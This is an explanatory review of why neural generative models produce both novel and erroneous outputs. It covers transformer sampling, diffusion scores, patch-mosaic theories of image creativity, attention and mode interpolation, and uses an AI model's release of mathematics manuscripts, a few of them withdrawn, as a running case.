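# What mechanisms explain creative and erroneous outputs of neural generative models

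## What creative and erroneous outputs are, and how models generate them

A generative model is a neural network trained on a large collection of examples to produce new items of the same kind. Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. Both kinds of model produce outputs that don't appear in their training data. Some of these are original and useful, while others are false or malformed, such as a reference to a nonexistent paper or a hand with seven fingers. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms to explain each kind of output, with enough overlap to raise the question of whether creativity and error have the same causes.

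On October 6, 2026, the AI company OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, which included both creative and erroneous outputs. *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a page of reports from Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, puts the number of problems solved or advanced at 372. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes these more exactly as 372 families of related results, where a family may include a main theorem along with its consequences or alternative proofs. One manuscript lowers the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows as the matrices get larger, from about 2.37 to 2.25. Another proves the Unique Games Conjecture, on which some complexity theorists had spent much of their careers.

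The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch reported that a sign error in one of them had invalidated an argument, and with it a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting statements. The blogger thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, noted that the three withdrawn papers had no proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

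The three withdrawals out of 722 don't give the model's error rate, because OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and left the failed attempts out of the release. (Sutherland has asked the company to publish those problems too.) The case is useful here because the same model, working in much the same way, produced both the breakthroughs and the broken proof. Most results came from one fixed procedure and a single prompt, and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The prompt told the model that even for an open problem "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution".

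### What counts as creative

*Creativity of Deep Learning* (Basalla, Schneider and vom Brocke, 2020) defines creativity as a process that generates something both novel and valuable, where "valuable" means that it serves its purpose. The definition builds on the work of the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who also required surprise. Neither novelty nor value is enough alone. A random scatter of shapes is novel but fails as a picture of a horse, and a few extra lines on an old painting may improve it without making it novel.

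Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins two or more familiar ideas. Exploratory creativity searches a known space of possibilities for something nobody has found. Transformational creativity changes the space by altering, removing or adding a dimension. The kinds overlap, since joining ideas is also a way of exploring.

Basalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of combinational creativity in neural networks, interpolation and recombination. A network interpolates when it produces something partway between two known items. For example, one design system let its user blend two chairs by mixing the network's internal descriptions of them. A network recombines when it takes some features from one item and some from another. Both operations also appear in explanations of error.

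Novelty also depends on what an output is compared with. An image can differ from every picture in the training set and still resemble thousands of pictures elsewhere. A proof of an open problem is novel in a stronger sense, because nobody had one before. Mathematics is unusual because value can also be checked, at least when a proof is written in Lean, while people have to judge the value of a poem or a portrait.

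### What counts as an error

The usual word for a generative model's error is hallucination, and it covers outputs that go wrong in different ways.

The most familiar error is a plausible but false statement. Examples include the sign error and invented references. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found that about one in 277 of those published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Retraction Watch reported that the sharpest rise coincided with the spread of AI writing tools.

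A statement can also lack support in the input. If a model summarises a company report and names a finance director whom the report never mentions, the summary is unfaithful even if the name is correct. Conversely, a summary that repeats a mistake in the report is faithful, so the repeated mistake is not an error by this standard.

Neither test applies to a picture that makes no statement, so researchers often call an image a hallucination when it falls outside the true data distribution, meaning all the images that the process behind the training data could have produced. Seven-fingered hands almost never appear in photographs of people, so a generator that draws them regularly has learned the wrong distribution. Applying this test strictly requires knowing the true distribution, which researchers mostly know only for artificial datasets they built themselves.

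All of these labels, including "creative", describe outputs. Chutaux (2026), in *Creativity in AI as Emergence from Domain-Limited Generative Models*, observes that researchers usually infer creativity from the finished product. The same is true of error. The three manuscripts counted as advances on October 6 and as mistakes on October 7, though the computation behind them had finished before either date. Chutaux also points out that artists and scientists have often found a use for an accident only in retrospect.

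An education journal's editorial illustrates how similar creative and erroneous outputs can be. At least nine of its 31 references pointed to nonexistent articles or gave the wrong journal or authors, and some credited real scholars with papers they had not written. Invented references can be a sign of language-model use, though nobody has established the cause in this case. As an operation, pairing a real name with a plausible title is combination, which is what Boden's first kind of creativity requires. But a model's useful combinations and its fabrications may still have different causes, and only experiments on the models can show whether they do.

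### How a transformer produces one token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use "large language model" for big transformers that process images and code as well as prose. Much of what follows therefore applies to more than text.

Suppose the text so far is "Schubert was born in". The model splits it into tokens and looks up a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token. Each vector is the starting value of a running total, called the residual stream, at that token's position. Every layer adds its result to this total.

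Each layer starts with attention. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream at every position, all three of them vectors. It then compares the query at the current position, *i*, with the key at each position *j* up to and including that one. The weight on position *j* is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

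where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights add up to one. The head mixes the value vectors in those proportions, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream. In the example, a head working at "in" might put most of its weight on "Schubert" and so bring information about the composer to the place where the next word is due. If the weight falls on the wrong word, the wrong information arrives instead.

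The feed-forward layer comes next and handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a function that pushes many of the results to or near zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. These layers hold much of what the model learned in training. For example, one layer might respond to the combination of "Schubert" and "born in" by adding a direction that favours "Vienna". Attention and feed-forward layers alternate, often dozens of times.

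After the last round, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix and obtains a logit, a raw number, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here *T* is the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation with the new token included in the input.

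A model could give high probability to both "Vienna" and "1797" after "Schubert was born in", and both would be true. It will also give some probability to "Salzburg", since plenty of text associates composers with Salzburg, and will sometimes pick it. Nothing in the procedure marks a token as true. In basic training the model learns to predict the next token in existing text, so it favours true continuations only to the extent that they are common. Later training, on human ratings or on problems with checkable answers, shifts the probabilities towards helpful and correct replies, but the model still generates text by the same steps.

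A model can also use part of its output to check the rest. According to thezvi, summaries of the reasoning behind the October manuscripts indicate that a large share of the effort went into verification. The model also generated those checks token by token.

### How a diffusion model produces one image

Training starts from a clean image. A program adds random noise to it in a known amount:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon$$

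The clean image is *x*₀ and the noise is *ε*. As the noise level *t* rises, *α* shrinks and *σ* grows until none of the image is left. Training adjusts the network to predict the noise from the noisy image and the noise level.

Any given noisy image could have come from many different clean ones, so the network cannot get this exactly right. The guess with the smallest average error is itself an average, over every clean image that might lie underneath, with more weight on the likelier candidates. Dividing the predicted noise by *σ* and reversing its sign gives the score function, the direction in which the noisy image should change to become more probable:

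$$\nabla_x \log p_t(x_t) \approx -\frac{\hat\varepsilon(x_t, t)}{\sigma_t}$$

To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise, gets the score from the network, changes the image slightly in that direction and lowers the noise level. It repeats this from a few times to a thousand. Some versions add a little new noise after each step, while in others all the randomness comes from the starting image. Early steps determine the broad layout and later ones fill in texture. When the user supplies a prompt, the network also receives an encoding of the words, and in many systems attention heads carry information from particular words to particular regions of the image.

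If a diffusion model's network learned the score of its finite training set perfectly, every run would end in a copy of a training image. Anything new in the model's output, good or bad, therefore depends on how the learned score differs from the exact one.

The two procedures also differ in how they can correct mistakes. A language model can't change a token once the software has drawn it, so any correction has to come later in the text. A diffusion model revises the entire image at every step, so an early flaw may still disappear, although little can change once most of the noise is gone.

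### Looking inside during generation

Researchers can't determine what caused an output from the output alone, so they examine the activity inside the network. They look for features, which are directions in that activity that represent recognisable concepts, such as a city or a famous person. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder addresses this by splitting the activity into many candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time. An attribution graph then shows, for one prompt, which features influenced other features and the output.

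Other methods alter the model's computation. Ablation removes or neutralises a component, such as an attention head, to see whether the output changes. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts and copy some of the internal activity from the first run into the second. If the second run's output changes to match the first's, the copied activity accounted for the difference. Steering adds or suppresses a feature during generation to change the model's behaviour.

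Intervening on a model can help show whether a feature causes an output, which observation alone cannot. Suppose a feature is active nearly every time a model invents a reference. The feature might drive the invention, or it might only respond to obscure subjects, about which the model also happens to invent references. Both explanations predict the same record of activity. To test them, a researcher can suppress the feature while keeping the prompt, the other settings and the random draws the same. If the model still invents references, the feature was not needed for them. If it stops, the feature had some part in producing them, unless the intervention damaged the model more generally, which is a real concern with all these methods.

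Researchers can also experiment on training by adding or removing examples, training again and comparing the two models, though this takes more compute. Training data attribution takes less compute than retraining and estimates which training examples a given output depended on.

### Where each explanation acts

Some candidate explanations trace these outputs to training. An image network has an inductive bias, a built-in limit or preference that determines how it generalises beyond its examples. If the bias leads the network to denoise small patches mostly independently of the rest of the image, it will combine pieces of different training images into a new picture, and may also put too many fingers on a hand. A related explanation involves modes, the separate clusters of similar examples in the data. The network learns a smoothed version of the score, which allows it to generate images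 that fall between two clusters, where there is no real data. Language models learn associations among words and ideas during training, and a prompt can bring together two that the training text rarely or never combined.

Attention acts later, inside the computation for a single token or denoising step. Even when the relevant fact is in the prompt or the model's memory, the output can be wrong because an attention head focused on the wrong word or the wrong part of the image.

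In the account based on failed internal checks, errors involve both training and generation. The model does not learn a fact during training, but this gap becomes an error only when, during generation, internal activity that should have led to "I don't know" fails to do so and the model guesses.

Sampling selects each token after the network has computed the probabilities. Even when those probabilities are sensible, sampling may pick an unlikely token, which the model then treats as part of the text it continues. An unlikely token can also lead to ideas that the most likely tokens would not have produced.

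A wrong sign in a proof could come from a misread symbol, a failed check or an unlucky draw during sampling. The October release includes the manuscripts and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but not the model itself, so readers cannot patch or ablate parts of it to find the cause.

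## Image models that assemble new pictures from training patches

The formula for the exact score of a finite training set shows why a diffusion model that learned it perfectly would only make copies. Call the training images $y_1, \dots, y_N$. Adding noise at level $t$ to image $y_i$ gives results that scatter around $\alpha_t y_i$, a fainter version of the image, with a spread of $\sigma_t$. The noisy training data therefore form $N$ overlapping clouds, and the score at a noisy image $x$ is the uphill direction on their sum:

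$$s(x,t)=\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}\sum_i w_i(x)\,(\alpha_t y_i - x),\qquad w_i(x)=\frac{\exp(-\|x-\alpha_t y_i\|^2/2\sigma_t^2)}{\sum_j \exp(-\|x-\alpha_t y_j\|^2/2\sigma_t^2)}$$

Each bracketed term points from the current image towards the faint version of one training image. The weight $w_i$ is the probability that $x$ started out as $y_i$, and the weights add up to one.

If the image is slightly closer to $y_1$ than to $y_2$, the pull towards $y_1$ is stronger. This creates positive feedback, because moving closer to $y_1$ raises its weight further. Falling noise also increases the difference between the weights. Suppose the squared distance to $y_1$ is smaller by 2. Even if the image doesn't move, the weight on $y_1$ is 2.7 times the weight on $y_2$ when $\sigma$ is 1, 55 times when $\sigma$ is 0.5, and about 9 million times when $\sigma$ is 0.25. The pull towards $y_2$ soon becomes negligible,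 and the image ends up as a copy of $y_1$. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, point out that with real pictures this happens very early, because images made of thousands of numbers lie far apart. Covering the gaps between them would take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

Trained networks behave differently from the exact formula. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) added a little noise to photographs that a network had not trained on, then ran a single denoising step. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel pictures of animals and vehicles. The network returned roughly the same photograph, while the exact formula replaced it with the nearest training image. The network had therefore learned a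 different score, and explaining its new images requires identifying that score.

### A score built from small windows

Kamb and Ganguli looked for the answer in the design of image networks. Many of these networks are convolutional, which means they slide the same small filters across the whole image. This gives them locality, meaning that the change to a pixel depends only on a window of nearby pixels. It also gives them translation equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the network can't treat a pixel differently because of its position.

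The best model with equivariance but not locality only reproduces training images shifted up, down or sideways. A model with locality but not equivariance can combine the top left of one training image with the bottom right of another, but each patch has to stay in its original position. A model with both can place a patch from anywhere in any training image anywhere in the new picture.

To find the best score under both limits, Kamb and Ganguli start from the fact that such a network applies one function to the window around every pixel. They choose the function that minimises the squared difference from the exact score, summed over all pixels and averaged over noisy images. For any given window contents, the minimum is an average of the exact score at the central pixel, taken over every noisy image and position where those contents appear. That average equals the score of a simpler distribution,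 the noisy patches cut from anywhere in the training images. These patches form clouds just as whole images do, so the earlier formula carries over with patches in place of images:

$$M(x,t)_u=\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}\sum_{v\in P} w_v\,(\alpha_t v_0 - x_u),\qquad w_v=\frac{\exp(-\|x_{\Omega(u)}-\alpha_t v\|^2/2\sigma_t^2)}{\sum_{v'\in P}\exp(-\|x_{\Omega(u)}-\alpha_t v'\|^2/2\sigma_t^2)}$$

Here $u$ is a pixel, $x_{\Omega(u)}$ is the window around it, $P$ is the set of all training patches of that size, and $v_0$ is the central pixel of patch $v$. The formula is called the equivariant local score. A generator that uses it needs no training, because the score is computed directly from the training patches.

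Every pixel now has its own set of weights, so the feedback that led to copying still operates, separately in each neighbourhood. Two pixels whose windows don't overlap can end up matched to patches from different training images, and neither has any immediate effect on the other.

Kamb and Ganguli also prove that if the process settles down as the noise goes to zero, every pixel in the finished image equals the central pixel of the training patch closest to its window. In the proof, the factor in front of the sum grows without limit as the noise vanishes, so the image can stop changing only if the sum itself goes to zero. By then all the weight is on the nearest patch, so the pixel must match that patch's centre. Since neighbouring windows overlap, this condition also restricts which patches can sit next to each other, and the result is a mosaic of patches whose joins match.

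The simplest example has two training images, one entirely black and one entirely white, and 3×3 windows that wrap around at the edges. There are only two training patches, so every pixel in a finished image is black or white and matches the majority of its window. A vertical white band two pixels wide meets this condition because the window around any of its pixels contains six white pixels and three black. A band one pixel wide does not, because the window contains only three white pixels. On an image 32 pixels wide, vertical bands alone allow nearly 4.9 million patterns, and larger rounded shapes add many more. The exact score would produce only the two training images. If the true data distribution also contains just those two images, all the other patterns are errors by that standard, though some might still be useful as textile designs.

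### Predicting individual pictures

The formula predicts a specific picture for each sample of starting noise, which makes the theory unusually easy to test. Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network without attention on four collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces (CelebA). One was a ResNet, here a short stack of convolutional layers in which a pixel can depend on a window of at most 17×17. The other was a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages and enlarges it again, so that a pixel can depend on the whole picture. They then gave the theory and each network the same 100 samples of starting noise and measured how closely the pixels agreed using *r*², where 1 is a perfect match.

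The theory doesn't predict the size of the window, but that is the only thing it needs from the trained network to predict the pictures. In both networks, the region that influences a pixel shrinks during generation, from a large part of the picture at high noise to about 3×3 pixels at the end. Kamb and Ganguli found the best window for each noise level by comparing their formula with the network on separate examples.

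The median scores were as follows, with the exact score, which only copies, as a baseline.

| Training images | Network | Patch formula | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | U-Net | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Digits | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Clothing | U-Net | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Clothing | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Faces | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.55 |
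| Faces | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.47 |

The CIFAR-10 rows are the most informative because the photographs are varied. Copying explains little of the output there, while the patch formula still explains most of it. Pictures of shirts are a weaker test because they are so alike that even a copy of the wrong shirt scores well.

The U-Net trained on faces is an exception to the full theory. Its score of 0.90 comes from the version with locality alone, in which patches keep their original positions. The version with equivariance scored 0.85. Eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same place in every CelebA picture, so position is useful information, and the U-Net can infer it from the borders of the image. Most convolutional networks treat the area outside the picture as zeros, which reveals how close a pixel is to the edge. The theory accounts for this by matching edge windows only to edge patches.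 When Kamb and Ganguli removed that clue by training a ResNet on digits with wraparound edges, its outputs looked more like textures than digits, as the formula predicted.

A model that works through local windows can still produce a recognisable shoe because the early windows are large enough to settle the rough outline, and later steps can also pass information from window to window. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, measured how distant pixels become statistically linked during generation in small convolutional models. On a toy dataset and on MNIST, the links grew as predicted by a simple theory of Brownian motion, the random drifting of particles.

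### Why some trousers have three legs

The networks trained on clothing also produced trousers with three legs, tops with three sleeves and shoes with two toes. The patch formula produced the same defects when it started from the same noise. These images are hallucinations in the sense that the true data distribution doesn't contain them.

Kamb and Ganguli trace errors such as extra trouser legs to the late stages of generation, when the windows in all their networks are less than about five pixels across. Suppose the lower half of an image contains three faint vertical shapes. The window around each one contains something that resembles part of a trouser leg, so the nearest training patches turn it into a clean trouser leg. No window is wide enough to include all three, so the computation doesn't depend on how many legs there are, and the finished image has three legs even though each patch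 is correct.

Novelty and malformation have the same cause in these networks. Separate windows can match patches from different garments, which makes new designs possible, but they can do so without regard to the total number of sleeves, which allows an extra one. The evidence is a set of matched pairs of pictures, which shows that this mechanism can produce such defects but not what share of them it causes. Another explanation for extra fingers is smoothing between separate kinds of example.

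*Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (2026) calls the error in the best local approximation to the score the *locality gap*. It corresponds to how much the best prediction for one region changes when the rest of the noisy image is also available. If the rest makes no difference, the gap is zero and a small window is enough. This is roughly true for the weave of a fabric, but a view of a figure's other two legs would considerably change the prediction for a possible third. The gap describes a single moment in generation and doesn't directly determine the quality of the finished picture.

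### What attention adds

Self-attention lets a network compare distant regions of the same image, which breaks the assumption of locality. Kamb and Ganguli nevertheless tested their unmodified formula on a publicly available U-Net with self-attention, pretrained on CIFAR-10. They reused the window sizes from their ResNet. The median *r*² was about 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the copying baseline.

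Some of this network's pictures were incoherent and looked much like the predicted mosaic. Others were coherent but looked little like it. The largest group showed recognisable objects that closely followed the mosaic's shapes and colours. These pictures often had a smoother background than the mosaic, and a clear foreground where the mosaic had only a patchwork.

Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models*, worked out what a single attention layer does at the end of a convolutional network. To get a formula, they assumed that each patch attends to only one other patch and that patches are statistically independent. Under these assumptions, the score moves each patch towards the nearest training patch, as before, and also towards the patch in the current image that it most resembles. This second pull favours features that are consistent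 across the picture.

They tested the idea on 2,048 images, each 4×4 pixels and divided into four blocks. Red, green, blue and yellow can be sorted into two pairs in three ways. Each image used one sorting throughout, and each block showed one of that sorting's two pairs. Red might be paired with green in one image and with blue in another, but never with both in the same image. A network that processes one block at a time can learn all the allowed pairs but cannot determine which sorting the rest of the image follows.

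The convolutional network kept to one sorting in 10.88% of its samples, not much better than the 5.38% for random pairs. With attention, the figure rose to 64.03%, but more than a third of the samples still broke the rule. The task resembles the trouser problem because every block can be correct while the whole is inconsistent. The dataset was designed to need attention, so these percentages don't carry over to photographs.

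In *How Do DiTs Denoise?*, Kang, Chen and Cheng (2026) studied diffusion transformers, larger models that rely on attention between patches and have no such convolutional windows. They measured how much worse a trained model reconstructed one patch when it had access to only some of the others rather than the full image. At high noise, the nearest patches worked about as well as the patches that attention favoured, and sometimes better. At low noise, the patches that attention favoured worked clearly better. With 32 patches allowed, those that attention selected for the particular image led to lower error than any fixed rule.

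Attention was most useful late in generation, when a convolutional network's windows have shrunk to a few pixels and extra legs appear. This would help explain why attention makes pictures more coherent, but the connection is still an inference because Kang and colleagues measured reconstruction error and did not count extra limbs. They also found that patches selected by one model's attention were useful to another model more than three times its size, trained on the same data, so which regions are informative seems to depend partly on the images themselves.

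### Whether locality comes from the network or the data

Lukoianov and colleagues argue that trained networks use small windows because of the training images. Convolution can't fully explain it, since a U-Net can use the whole picture and a transformer has no built-in preference for nearby patches, yet both develop locality.

Their argument starts with the best denoiser that does nothing except multiply the noisy image by a fixed matrix, known as the Wiener filter. It breaks an image into principal components, which are patterns of variation shared across the training set, such as overall brightness or a light top above a dark bottom. It then keeps a fraction of each pattern:

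$$\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda^2+\sigma_t^2}$$

where $\lambda^2$ is the amount by which training images vary along the pattern. A pattern with a variance of 4 keeps 80% of its strength when the noise variance is 1, and 20% when it is 16. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar colours, so the strongest patterns are broad and smooth. At high noise only these survive, and the filter averages over a wide area. At low noise nearly everything survives, and each pixel depends mostly on itself. The shrinking window therefore appears in a calculation that involves no neural network.

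On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer developed similar patterns of sensitivity to surrounding pixels, and both patterns resembled the Wiener filter's. On a collection of centred faces, the patterns followed correlations across the face, such as those between the two eyes, and were no longer compact squares.

The strongest evidence comes from changing the training data. Lukoianov and colleagues added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, always in the same place but in a random colour, and trained a new U-Net from scratch. At low noise, the region that influenced the central pixel took on the shape of a W. The architecture was the same, so the training images must have caused the change.

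In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) kept the training data fixed at 1,000 CelebA faces, varied the U-Net, and generated images from the same noise each time. The standard U-Net, which shrinks the image three times before enlarging it, generated fairly realistic faces that matched nobody in the training set. A version with a fourth shrinking stage, which widens the region a pixel can depend on, mostly copied training faces. A version with only two stages produced badly distorted faces.

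Levine and Weiss also made two changes that did not affect the maximum window size. Reducing the number of channels, and so the network's capacity, made the faces blurry. Using wraparound edges made the network place facial features without regard to where they belong. They conclude that neither the data nor locality explains creativity by itself, and that a diffusion model succeeds only when the biases built into its architecture match the data.

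These experiments are easier to reconcile than the papers' conclusions. The W experiment shows that data can determine which parts of an image a network uses, within the range its architecture allows, and the experiment with 1,000 faces shows that this range matters. Lukoianov and colleagues accept that architecture affects image quality, but they say its primary role is to capture patterns of locality already in the data. That seems to understate its role, since changing the architecture can make a network copy training faces instead of producing new ones. But copying is easier with a training set as small as 1,000 images, and stopping training early can also prevent it. The difference between three and four stages might be much smaller with a million faces.

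Levine and Weiss also prove results for simpler models. A linear denoiser always generates samples from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training data. Two datasets that share those statistics therefore give the same output distribution, even if one has two clusters and the other has three. A network with a bottleneck squeezes each image into *h* numbers before rebuilding it. Its outputs must lie on a surface of *h* dimensions, so it can't reproduce a distribution that needs more.

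Bottlenecks can also produce new images without locality. Levine and Weiss trained networks with no convolution on the same 1,000 faces. The one with a bottleneck of 1,000 copied the training set, while those with bottlenecks of 500 and 100 generated new faces with less detail. Locality wasn't sufficient either, because a denoiser made from polynomials still failed to produce good new faces when they added shrinking windows to it. Assembling patches is thus one way a model can fall short of the exact score and generate new images, and whether those images look realistic depends on more than the window.

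### How good the predictions are

Lukoianov and colleagues replaced the square windows in the patch formula with regions calculated from the training data. On CIFAR-10, this gave an *r*² of 0.59, compared with 0.30 for Kamb and Ganguli's version and 0.41 for the Wiener filter alone. The original tests of Kamb and Ganguli's version found much higher scores on the same dataset, 0.90 and 0.95, partly because the two groups were predicting the outputs of different networks. They may also have scored the match differently, since the later paper's measure can fall below zero, while the earlier paper labels its scores as correlations.

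In *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) rebuilt the competing formulas in one framework and compared them all with the same trained network on the same 1,000 samples of starting noise. On CIFAR-10, Kamb and Ganguli's formula scored 0.66 and the data-based version 0.69. The best patch formula scored 0.76. It replaced the hard-edged windows with graded ones tuned to imitate a trained network, and added synthetic images to the pool of patches. A second neural network scored 0.93. The patch formulas' images had the right overall structure but contained fine-grained artefacts and lacked coherence across the whole picture.

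The Wiener filter scored an *r*² of 0.72, higher than both earlier patch formulas, although it doesn't assemble patches. It can only produce Gaussian samples, and its pictures had exaggerated colours. A fairly high *r*² evidently requires little more than the right layout and shading. By mean squared error, the data-based formula beat the filter, but Kamb and Ganguli's did not. These scores can show that a formula is missing something, but they are poor evidence for choosing between mechanisms. The matching three-legged trousers are more persuasive, because a copy or a blur would be unlikely to reproduce such a specific mistake.

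The word "mosaic" can also be taken too literally. Niedoba and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on non-overlapping parts of a dataset produced nearly identical images from the same noise. Their outputs therefore can't have depended on particular source patches. Many patches must be interchangeable, such as one stretch of blue sky and another.

### From small networks to text-to-image systems

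Most of these experiments used images between 28 and 64 pixels wide with a single subject. Large text-to-image systems produce much bigger pictures with several objects, follow a written prompt and use attention throughout. Many also compress the image before they denoise it, so a patch in their internal grid is a block of compressed code rather than a piece of the visible picture.

The patch formula also requires too much computation to apply directly at that scale. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 1,024 pixel positions each, so the formula must compare every window with about 51 million patches at every step. Niedoba and colleagues left Kamb and Ganguli's full formula out of their tests on 64×64 images, partly because of the computation required.

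The closest evidence comes from Kang and colleagues' study of diffusion transformers that generate images of up to 256×256 pixels. Some of these models work on compressed images. In the models trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, reconstruction error fell quickly as more of the surrounding picture became available, and a patch needed less context as the noise decreased. These models are therefore approximately local, although the useful context varies from image to image and can include patches that aren't next to each other.

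Kang and colleagues propose that attention gathers the relevant context and the feed-forward layers then predict the clean patch from patterns stored in their weights. To test this, they took a model trained on one set of faces, adapted it to a related set, and moved parts of the adapted model back into the original. Moving the query and key matrices, which determine which positions attention draws from, left the pictures close to the original model's. Moving the value and output matrices along with the feed-forward layers transferred much more of the new style, including changes in face shape.

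If large systems work this way, they too build pictures from local patterns, but the patterns are learned and the selection depends on the image. That would not establish whether too little context late in generation causes the extra fingers on people in their images. Researchers could test this by restricting how far attention can reach during the last steps and counting the fingers in the resulting images.

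## Image models that blend separate kinds of example

Malformed hands may have a cause unrelated to windows or patches. Data often fall into separate clusters, or modes, with nothing in between. A photograph can show a left or right hand, for instance, but not something halfway. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed that diffusion models sometimes generate samples in the empty region between two clusters. They named this mode interpolation and suggested it explains extra and missing fingers. Hallucination here again means an output outside the true data distribution.

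### Three clusters on a line

The simplest case uses single numbers instead of images. Aithal and colleagues trained a small network on 50,000 numbers from three equally common clusters, centred on 1, 2 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.05 each. A sample at 1.5 lies ten standard deviations from the nearest centre. The true density there is less than 10⁻²¹ of its value at a centre, so no dataset of realistic size would include such a number. Yet some of the 100 million samples they generated with the network fell between the clusters.

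The reason lies in the shape of the score. Near 1.5, only the clusters at 1 and 2 matter. Once almost no noise is left, the true score is

$$s(x)\approx\frac{w_1(1-x)+w_2(2-x)}{0.05^2},\qquad \frac{w_2}{w_1}=\exp\left(\frac{x-1.5}{0.05^2}\right)$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the probabilities that the sample belongs to each cluster. At 1.51, the cluster at 2 is already 55 times as likely as the cluster at 1, and the score is about +189. At 1.49 it is about −189. The true score therefore changes from a strong push left to a strong push right over a distance of 0.02.

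The network learned a gentle slope instead of this jump. Training does little to correct the slope, because at low noise almost no training examples fall in the gap. Near 1.5 the learned push is too weak, so a sample can still be between the clusters when generation ends. When Aithal and colleagues used the true score instead of the network's, no samples landed in the gaps.

Fewer samples fell between clusters when the model took more sampling steps or the clusters were farther apart. When the third cluster was moved from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2. More training data also reduced the number of in-between samples, but this result is harder to interpret because every network made 10,000 passes through its data, so one with 500,000 examples also received about 20 times as many updates as one with 25,000.

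In Aithal and colleagues' test with 25 clusters in a square grid, the stray samples blended clusters that were side by side, and hardly ever diagonal ones. When they rotated the grid into a diamond, the stray samples still lay between nearest neighbours.

### How much depends on the sampler

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, tested the role of smoothing by making a network's score smoother. They trained the network on data clustered at 1, 1.5 and 2, with a penalty on large weights. The stronger the penalty, the smoother the score became and the more samples landed in the gaps between clusters.

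They also proved that the model's density at a distance δ from the data is at least

$$C\exp\left(-S\delta-\tfrac{L}{2}\delta^2\right)$$

where *C* is the lowest density at the edge of the data, *S* is the score's largest size and *L* is the fastest rate at which it changes. A network with finite *S* and *L* must therefore put some probability in the gaps. The bound falls as *L* rises, but a falling lower bound doesn't prove that the density itself falls, so the experiment is better evidence than the theorem.

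Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* that a sample can get stuck between clusters even with the exact score. They compared two common samplers that can use the same trained network. DDPM adds new noise after each step, and DDIM does not. With either sampler, a sample first approaches the line between the two nearest clusters and then moves along it. At the midpoint, the pulls toward the two clusters cancel. This balance is unstable, but a sample that starts very close to the midpoint moves away slowly and may not reach a cluster before sampling ends. The noise that DDPM adds helps the sample move away from the midpoint.

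On the 25-cluster grid, DDIM produced more in-between samples than DDPM regardless of the number of steps, so skipping steps doesn't explain the difference. Adding a few noisy steps near the end of a DDIM run reduced the number of these samples.

This doesn't rule out smoothing. Ashiq and colleagues note that with the exact score both samplers should, under mild conditions, produce the same distribution. That distribution puts almost no probability in the gaps, so only a negligible share of starting points can get stuck there. A smoothed score pushes samples away from the midpoint less strongly, which widens the region where they stall. The sampler then affects how many escape.

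### From numbers to shapes and hands

To study the effect in pictures, Aithal and colleagues made 5,000 black-and-white training images, each divided into three columns. A triangle could appear only in the first column, a square only in the second and a pentagon only in the third, each with a probability of one half. No training image therefore contained the same shape twice, but about 5% of the images generated by the trained model did.

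Averaging the pixels of two training images would give two faint squares, so Aithal and colleagues looked for the blending in the network's internal activity. They mapped the activity at the U-Net's narrowest layer in two dimensions. Images with a square at the top and images with a square at the bottom formed separate regions, and generated images with two squares appeared between them. Such maps can distort distances, so this result supports blending but doesn't prove it.

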